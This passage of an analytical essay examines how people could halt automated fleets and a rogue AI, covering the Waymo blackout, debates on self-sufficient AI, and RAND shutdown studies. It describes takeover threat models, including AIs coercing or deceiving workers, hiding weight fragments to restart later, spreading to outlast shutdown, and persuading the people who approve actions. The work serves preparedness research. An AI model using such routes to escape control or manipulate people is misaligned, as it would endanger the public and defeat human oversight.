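However, a strike has serious legal limits as an emergency measure against an AI. Labor contracts like this one normally forbid strikes while they are in force, and US law lets the President ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. President Biden chose not to ask in 2024, but a President who wanted an AI-run port to keep working could.

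At Qingdao, an employer facing a walkout would have to replace nine operators per ship instead of 60 workers. A strike there is unlikely partly because of automation, but also because China has no legally protected right to strike and allows only the official union. Rotterdam is a better test of how automation affects strikes, because it has both highly automated terminals and independent unions. In October 2025, a strike by its lashers, who secure containers on ships, stopped most container handling for several days. A few hundred people could do this because machines had not yet taken over their job. A port that also automated lashing could no longer be stopped this way, even if it still employed many people in other jobs.

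### How Waymo supervises its taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at about 70, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain what to do, and the software can accept or reject their answers. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

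The agents work at four centers, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Nobody from Waymo is in the car, but the company's roadside crews can fetch it.

The ratio of cars to agents doesn't show how much help the cars need. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven US companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo's fleet has grown since February. A June recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles. If the number of agents had not changed, each would have had about 55 cars.

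### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

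At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. In a filing to California regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo said that traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars, since no more than 829 different cars could have stalled.

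More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go and retrieve the car.

A rough calculation shows how easily such a staff can fall behind. The number of agents kept busy is

requests per minute × minutes per request

If the 7,000 crossings took place over six hours, there were about 20 a minute. Suppose each led to a one-minute request and the rest of the fleet already kept 50 of the 70 agents busy. All 70 would then be occupied. If crossings doubled at the busiest time, 90 requests would arrive each minute, but the agents could answer only 70. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last in line would wait more than four minutes.

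Waymo supplied only the figures of 7,000 crossings and 70 agents, and its cars ask for confirmation at only some dark lights, so the actual requests must have been fewer, longer or more bunched together. But one agent can serve 43 cars only because the cars normally need help at different times, and a blackout makes hundreds of them need it at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

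The cars stopped and waited, as their designers intended, but they were blocking streets. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, including one 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. The surge in requests from cars had also slowed Waymo's answers to the people trying to get those cars moved.

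Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55. Most of the city's incident reports came after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8:24 the chief executive wrote that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base, so clearing the streets took up to two and a half hours after the company decided to stop. Service resumed in most areas the next day.

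Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. An immediate stop command would have made things worse by freezing hundreds of them in traffic. Stanford CIS, a law school center, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them may require moving particular cars first.

All of this relied on software that still worked and followed commands. Human taxi drivers could park if they lost contact with their dispatcher, but officials who were stopping the fleet because they no longer trusted its software couldn't rely on the cars to park themselves. If 20 crews had to collect all 829 cars by hand and each car took half an hour, the job would take about 21 hours.

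### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions to human agents. These changes should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but partly by removing a human check. As fleets grow, companies will have a strong reason to fix bottlenecks this way instead of hiring more agents.

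California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. City officials had to plead by phone in December, but local emergency officials can now legally close an area to driverless cars by sending an electronic message. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving it. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size and speed, and where and in what weather it operates, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

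The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that at one corner, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. An order to leave within minutes is of little use when the street is already full. Lurie then asked the state for further standards covering major events and emergencies.

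Regulators have had more success with restrictions imposed in advance. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways after three had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The same day, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A week later, it paused all service in San Francisco because several cars had gotten stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

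Waymo can stop offering rides quickly, but its cars keep meeting new conditions in which they stop in the wrong place. A major earthquake would be much harder to handle, because it could damage roads, power and phone networks at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

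### One control room or several

The table compares the ways of stopping these fleets. The entries for mines and ports describe common designs, and details vary between sites.

| Way of stopping | Mine trucks | Port carriers | Waymo taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, nearby | Portable stop transmitters | Emergency stop buttons | First responders disengage the car and drive it away |
| Across a zone | Controller closes part of the mine | Someone opens a gate in the fence | Officials close an area electronically |
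| Central command | Halts the fleet | Halts the terminal | Suspends rides and recalls cars |
| Link fails | Truck stops | Carrier stops | Car may pull over if it needs help and can't get it |
| Who is in the way | The mine's own traffic | Ships and cargo | Everyone using the street |

A central command is by far the fastest way to stop a whole fleet, but an intruder or an AI that takes over the control room can also command every machine in it. Remote advice can also lead a car to do something dangerous. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

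Someone who can't get into the control room might still be able to cut its link to the machines. That would stop mine trucks, which usually halt when the link fails, but not machines that keep running without it, as the hacked Polish wind farms did. Halting is the better design where an unexpected stop is harmless, as it is in most of a mine but not on a street that ambulances use.

Spreading the staff over several centers protects against a local failure, but the company still has to decide how many centers must agree to a halt. Suppose there are two centers, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of taking over each. If either center can halt the fleet alone, the attacker has about a 2 percent chance of being able to halt it and a 0.01 percent chance of controlling both centers and blocking a legitimate halt. If both centers must agree, these chances are reversed.

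A mine with two control centers should probably let either one stop everything. A taxi company could let either center tell cars to pull over, but require both to agree before stopping them where they are. In practice the centers are unlikely to be independent, because they normally share software and accounts. Waymo's four centers would all be useless if an attacker controlled the system that connects them to the cars.

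Remote agents could also refuse to work. If all 70 of Waymo's agents logged off, cars in its fleet of thousands would begin to stall as they met situations they couldn't handle. This would strand cars in the street, as the blackout did, unless the agents first helped to bring them in. If only one of the four centers refused, the other three could take over part of its work.

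## When AI could keep itself running without people

Today's AI systems depend on people in many industries, because taxi fleets need remote agents, mines need mechanics and data centers need technicians. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a forecasting milestone. AI systems would reach it if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

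### What the definition demands

Robots would first have to maintain the power plants, power lines and data centers, and replace whatever wore out. That would only keep the existing AIs running. The AIs could fit more copies on the same chips by rewriting their own code, but only up to a point. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. Over decades, the AIs would also need substitutes for scarce materials and some protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

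The definition covers what companies have installed as well as what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power plant through robots, but if people were still running the plants when they died, it wouldn't have the robots it needed to take over. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability existed.

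In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring progress by how much output an industry would lose if nobody could work in it. Every major industry would still lose 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming far more productive, but without people they would stand idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything by themselves. She warns that people may not notice when AI research reaches it, because nobody hands work to machines that can barely do it. People may also not notice it in power plants and mines, where the only direct test would be to send everyone home.

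Cotra ties self-sufficiency to extinction because an AI that killed everyone before it could keep itself running would soon lose power. Its dependence on people gives them some protection, but only against an AI that wants to keep running and understands what it depends on. An AI that misjudged its dependence, or needed only a few more weeks to reach its goal, might not be deterred.

Cotra also warns that AIs could take control of the world much earlier and keep it while people still did important physical work. The AIs might manipulate or force people into building whatever else they needed. She therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safeguards.

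### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still rare. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people forecast badly because they confuse the stages of a technology. He says that just getting from a new research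 idea to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years.

### Hands, breakdowns and repairs

Lee thinks the bodies of today's humanoid robots are inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that the software controlling the robots is the bigger obstacle.

Some of the best evidence for her side comes from machines that people control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Crude hardware can therefore do skilled work when a person controls it. But Binder also says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't go, so the manipulators were presumably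 slower or costlier than a worker on site.

Durability is a stronger objection. Lee contrasts a million-dollar prototype that needs repair after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Figure's humanoids at BMW took 11 months to log 1,250 hours, so buyers can't yet count on recovering their money that quickly.

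However, frequent breakdowns matter less for survival than for profit. If each robot broke once a week and another robot needed eight hours to fix it, repairs would take up about 5 percent of the fleet's time. A company that could hire people instead might reject such robots, but AIs with no human workers left would have to accept the lost time, and could do so as long as they had spare parts.

### Building enough robots

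Lee agrees that growth will be fairly predictable once factories are producing good robots. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from the first fully capable prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

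They then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output were 10 million in 2031 and doubled every year, total production would pass 100 million in 2034. That is faster than Lee expects, but the projection uses the top of their plausible range and assumes a leap in ability that hasn't happened. Making 10 million a year would also require 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers until robots could do that work.

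### What chip workers know

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

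The personal blog post *Silicon Leash* argues that nobody can extract such knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate, and that even a superhuman AI would depend on them for at least a decade. That seems plausible for making new chips, but existing chips mostly keep working for years, so the experts' refusal would limit an AI's growth long before it threatened the AI's survival.

Lee also questioned whether automating chip plants would pay, since the machines might not run much faster without people. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand quickly enough, and new American plants struggle to find trained staff. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that they lack experts rather than manual workers, in which case robots alone wouldn't help much.

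The profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain, where thousands of small suppliers make parts that few people think about. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs at these suppliers at around the same time, much as language models learned coding and essay writing together.

### Routes that need no humanoids

Companies could automate with specialized machines instead of humanoids. Lee expects them to do this, but he expects automation to stall at 95 to 99 percent of each job, with a person hired to carry parts to the machine or repair it. He would therefore take a rapid rise in cheap humanoids as the clearest sign that he was wrong. Cotra would track how much of the AI supply chain had been taken over by machines of any shape.

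Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee concedes that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but says it could take decades. They disagree about how quickly an AI much smarter than people could invent things, which can't be determined from today's robot statistics.

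### Thousands of people or tens of millions

An AI population that needed some people would not be self-sufficient, but it could still be very dangerous. Cotra asked Lee to imagine one sustained by about a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of workers, but he agreed that AI could run such a society a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely. He hoped nobody would put up with it.

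In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI-directed labor to come before fully automatic factories because it doesn't require better robots. An AI would use workers' phones to watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. They add in a footnote that people might become easier to replace.

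Cotra then clarified that her thousands of people would work alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because the tasks left for people are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, somebody has to be in Chile. Others have to climb poles and crawl under floors to repair cables. By the end he was unsure whether the number of people needed was in the millions or hundreds of millions.

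Lee's point about geography is good, but it doesn't by itself show that tens of millions of people would be needed. Suppose that the supply chain has 20,000 essential sites, a number invented for illustration, and that each needs one person present at all times. That takes about five employees per site, or 100,000 people in total, and traveling crews could reduce the number. The total would reach tens of millions only if each site needed hundreds of workers, as many do now, or if the AIs had to sustain something close to the whole modern economy.

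The answer also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. An AI at one large site could run for a year with about a dozen server technicians, a few mechanics and a power supply. If it needed new chips for decades, it would also need miners and chip engineers.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but nobody has counted. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs as that number falls, because if only a few thousand or a few hundred were needed, "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for a takeover.

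### When refusal stops working

Refusal by a few people can stop an industry only if others can't take their place. If an AI needs n workers and S people are able to do the job, the AI runs short only when the share refusing exceeds

1 − n / S

| Workers needed | People able to do the job | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 million | More than 17% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | More than 17% |
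| 1,000 | 1 million | More than 99.9% |

A thousand specialists can have as much power to stop an AI by refusing to work as ten million ordinary workers. Refusal fails when an AI can talk almost anyone through the work over an earpiece. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since people displaced from the other 19 could move into the remaining jobs. This is reassuring for economic growth, but it also means that anyone who walked out to stop an AI would have about 19 possible replacements.

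Replacement workers are scarce at present. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US power and grid companies and their suppliers need half a million more workers, often with three to four years of training. Apprenticeships took in 45,000 people in 2024, when the industry needed 65,000 a year. By raising demand for these workers, AI is for now increasing their power to refuse to work, though AI-directed labor could shorten the training their replacements need.

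The absolute number of people matters more when an AI, or an owner protecting one, tries to buy their loyalty. It would cost $1 billion a year to pay a thousand people $1 million each, and $500 billion a year to pay ten million people $50,000 each.

A large workforce is also hard to keep quiet. Lee argued in the comments on an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that an AI trying to build killer robots would need permits and a big skilled workforce, and that some of those workers would become suspicious and tell the government. If each worker had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 percent with ten workers, 63 percent with a hundred and almost 100 percent with a thousand.

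But workers can't report wrongdoing they don't recognize. Lee's readers replied that an AI could earn money from remote jobs and hire people in distant cities, or blackmail someone after hacking their email. Another reader noted that Amazon's warehouse staff already follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack. Workers are even easier to deceive when the work itself is innocent, because keeping a data center's pumps running looks the same whether the AI inside is answering customers or breaking into banks.

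Coercion works best on simple tasks. An AI watching through a head-mounted camera could tell at once whether a worker had turned the right valve. It would have much more trouble telling whether a chip engineer was stumped by a fault or pretending to be. As AI-directed labor breaks skilled jobs into visible steps, workers become easier to replace and to supervise under threat.

Refusal also takes effect at different speeds along the supply chain. If power plant operators walked out, data centers without their own power supply could stop within days, whereas a miners' walkout might go unnoticed downstream until stockpiles ran out. A general boycott could hold back an AI's growth for years, but only the trades closest to the power supply could help in an emergency.

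One of Lee's readers proposed that repair robots take orders only from an operator on site, with each operator controlling up to ten robots. A million robots would then need at least 100,000 operators on duty, far too many to bribe in secret. Another reader objected that some countries would break the rule to gain an advantage, and that inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a robot had a hidden wireless link.

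### Surviving on scavenged chips

Some writers on AI safety forums doubt that an AI would need a whole industry before it could survive alone. One imagines that everyone has died, leaving a human-level AI that runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two simple robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last about 30 years and people would leave behind an enormous number of chips, so the AI would have decades to learn to make new ones. It could perhaps draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow for commercial production but needs much simpler machines.

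A critic replied that power stations would fail within days or weeks without people, leaving the AI no time to build anything. This is true of AIs in ordinary data centers. When he realized that the scenario relied on off-grid solar panels, he conceded that the AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and painfully.

Another objection is that the scenario assumes human-level AI will fit on one chip. Huawei's test of DeepSeek V3 used 80 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would draw 120 kilowatts and need roughly 1,200 large solar panels, plus batteries for the night. Two robots would take a long time to assemble all of this, and their AI would need power from the start.

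Robots built from salvaged parts may also be worse than the ones that built them. The population grows only if each robot builds more than one working successor before it wears out. Suppose that the first robot builds two, and that each new generation builds 30 percent fewer per robot than the last. The generations would number 2, 2.8 and 2.7 robots on average, then shrink toward zero. An AI that started with a thousand factory-made robots and a warehouse of spare parts would have a much better chance of keeping itself running.

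If the scavenging argument is right, an AI's dependence on people would protect them less than Cotra's definition suggests, since the AI could kill everyone long before it controlled a working industry. That would be a large gamble, though, and one forum commenter thought the AI would do better to wait. The argument also assumes that nobody is left to interfere, since anyone still alive could take two robots and a solar panel apart with hand tools.

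## RAND's studies of shutdown as a last resort

If an AI had already copied itself to computers in many countries, officials could not stop it by cutting the power in one place. RAND, an American research organization known for its early work on nuclear strategy, published several studies of this problem in 2025. For one, it ran a simulated crisis with officials and analysts. Another examines measures as extreme as shutting down the Internet.

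### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND began in the spring of 2025. Players played the senior officials on the US National Security Council and had two hours to recommend a response to the President.

In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

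RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, but the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread, so the exercise can't show how likely such a spread is, but it is better evidence of what officials would find missing if it happened.

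In all four runs, players wanted to switch off machines that the agents might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the agents reached it. They also considered isolating data centers and disabling robots, drones and vehicles. The most extreme suggestion was to use electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Some players wanted to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

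### What held the players back

In the first half, players couldn't settle on a response because they didn't know who was attacking. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly, and the United States could hardly do both at once.

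The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. One was isolating data centers that might be compromised, so officials might be able to agree on this physical measure early, while still arguing about the rest.

The players also didn't know which systems to switch off. Without a list of the most vulnerable ones, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines are run by private companies and some are imported, and the government would rely on network owners to tell it what the AI was doing. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command. Players in two runs discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil rights.

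Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to give orders. In every run, players expected to need backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Some players in every run also wanted AI to help defend against the attack. An order closing every large data center would stop that defensive AI too, so officials would need to decide beforehand which sites to keep on.

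The players mainly asked for a way to analyze AI models and attacks quickly, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Smith and colleagues present these as areas for investment and plan to run the exercise again with some of them in place to see whether they help. Many players doubted that anything would work once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half.

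The Institute for Security and Technology found similar gaps in a smaller crisis. Its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two 2025 exercises in which an AI company lost control of a system. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

### Why one breaker is not enough

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a much easier case. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. But the agents' weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's own computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that somebody could have unplugged those computers by hand if everything else had failed.

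Vox notes that commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers. Their developers know where they run and can order every site to shut down, so running in several places doesn't by itself make them hard to stop. Stopping an AI is much harder if it has copied its weights to computers whose owners don't know it is there.

Suppose that an AI is running at n sites and that each attempt to shut one down has an independent 99 percent chance of working. The chance of stopping every copy is

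0.99ⁿ

If each site had an independent 99 percent chance of being shut down, the chance of shutting down all of them would be 90 percent for 10 sites, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. If one copy survived and the number of copies doubled every day, the AI would be back at 300 sites in a little over eight days. These rates are invented, and a large model might struggle to grow so fast because each running copy may need dozens of leading chips, although a stored copy needs only disk space.

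Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when officials begin to relax. Such an AI would run very slowly, but the example shows why officials couldn't assume that an AI was gone just because every large data center was shut down.

He sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect only a single data center. The next level restricts data centers, networks or robots more widely, and the most severe shuts down power and production across whole regions. He expects a sudden jump after the first level, because an AI that has escaped one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three others. This seems right for an AI that spreads by breaking into computers, but a company could also lose control of a model running at five known sites.

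A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither of two rival powers could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. To shut those sites down, a government would need cooperation from people in the other country.

### Nuclear pulses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures against an AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens a catastrophe soon. All three could affect the whole world, and the United States might be able to take them alone at short notice. Vermeer left out cutting power to data centers because it is a local measure, though he thinks local measures would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

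One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send a pulse of energy to the ground that creates sudden voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. A rough estimate of the voltage is

field strength × length of wire

At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, a wire one centimeter long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, so the same wire indoors would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that large data centers are especially well shielded. He says nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

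One explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Bigger bombs would not help much, because the field levels off near its peak. There would also have to be pauses between detonations so the atmosphere could recover, which might give the AI time to react.

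The pulse could do catastrophic damage to the electricity grid. Many data centers have their own generators, so an AI might keep running after homes and hospitals had lost power. Vermeer also warns that shielded robots or backups could let the AI recover after people had crippled the equipment they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable and suggests that officials who know where the AI is running might instead cut power to that cluster or region.

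### Shutting down the Internet

The purpose of an Internet shutdown would be to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from working together, but it would not stop copies already running. Vermeer considers three methods, which officials could combine.

| Method | What it would take | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the big backbone networks stop announcing routes to one another | Control of nearly all of these companies at once, most of them probably outside the United States | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
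| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Use private lines, satellites and links within countries |

The naming system is the easiest of these for the United States to reach, but Vermeer doubts that losing it would hinder a capable AI much. He calls the system "a solution to a human problem". People could still find most websites at first, because many computers keep copies of the records, but most lookups would fail after about a day.

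Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents, and a few large exchanges handle a disproportionate share of it. But the world has more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible, and that cutting the busiest connections would slow the AI but not isolate it. Gruetzemacher replies that disrupting an AI doesn't require a complete shutdown, though he also expects the AI to keep spreading.

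Gaining this delay would cause serious harm, because banking, traffic control, public safety and many factories depend on the Internet. Machines that keep their last settings when they lose their connection, as the hacked Polish wind farms did, could continue to follow the AI's instructions. Officials would also have to coordinate the search for the remaining copies without the Internet.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

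Vermeer's third option is to release specialized AI programs. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. The other would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it.

He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an Internet shutdown, but he also calls them highly speculative. A hunter might need as much freedom as the AI it was chasing, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's main advantage is that it could legitimately use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

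The hunters spread over networks, so they need the networks to be working. Vermeer suggests using them first and then cutting the Internet, with nuclear pulses as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would first contain the AI by shutting down its infrastructure, then use such programs to remove what was left. Gruetzemacher's order seems better when officials know which sites to disconnect, because staff can cut a site's power in minutes and nobody knows how long a hunt would take. The hunters could then search isolated machines a few at a time.

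Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools would probably not be reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. He notes that the options are poor partly because he assumed one country would act alone and without preparation. Governments that had already agreed on a plan could each shut down sites in their own territory.

### Safeguards that could hold against a smarter AI

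Vermeer is more hopeful about protecting infrastructure beforehand. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even an AI far more capable than people would have to obey the laws of mathematics and physics, so engineers can base defenses on those limits.

Their example is a secret message that an AI wants to read. The senders add stronger protection as the AI becomes more capable, and end with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so extra intelligence doesn't help. The AI would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over.

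Requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder. If an AI had an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each of four people, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of persuading them all. The AI would do better if it could fool them all with the same false evidence, but each attempt gives somebody a chance to notice and report it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want such defenses to make an attack slower and easier to detect, so that people have time to respond.

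Requiring approvals makes more sense for restarting a data center than for stopping it. Any one of the four people could open the breaker, but all four would have to agree to close it again. Similarly, a mine should probably let either of its control centers halt the trucks.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a user posting as Otto, responds to the RAND report behind this argument. Otto objects that people have already beaten many of the safeguards that RAND finds promising. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Otto also argues that improving safeguards through repeated testing could take years, which people might not have if AI advanced quickly.

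Otto's main objection is that the safeguards would have to work almost everywhere. An AI might threaten people with weapons, poisoned food or water, damaged nuclear plants or hacked cars, and it would need only one weakness that could kill enough of them. Protecting one water plant very well doesn't protect the next one. He still wants people to try, because defenses around infrastructure would work against anyone's AI, including models that criminals can download and modify.

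The objection is strongest for weapons, because a single failure could be catastrophic. It applies less to the equipment that keeps an AI running. If people kept control of the power at most large data centers, they could greatly reduce an AI's computing capacity even if they lost control at some sites.

### What would have to be ready

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., July 2025) found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that governments and companies had no shared view of which warning signs mattered. It recommends agreeing on both beforehand, keeping better track of large computing resources, and protecting employees who report problems. It also recommends that developers prepare containment measures they can apply quickly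 and rehearse how to escalate an incident.

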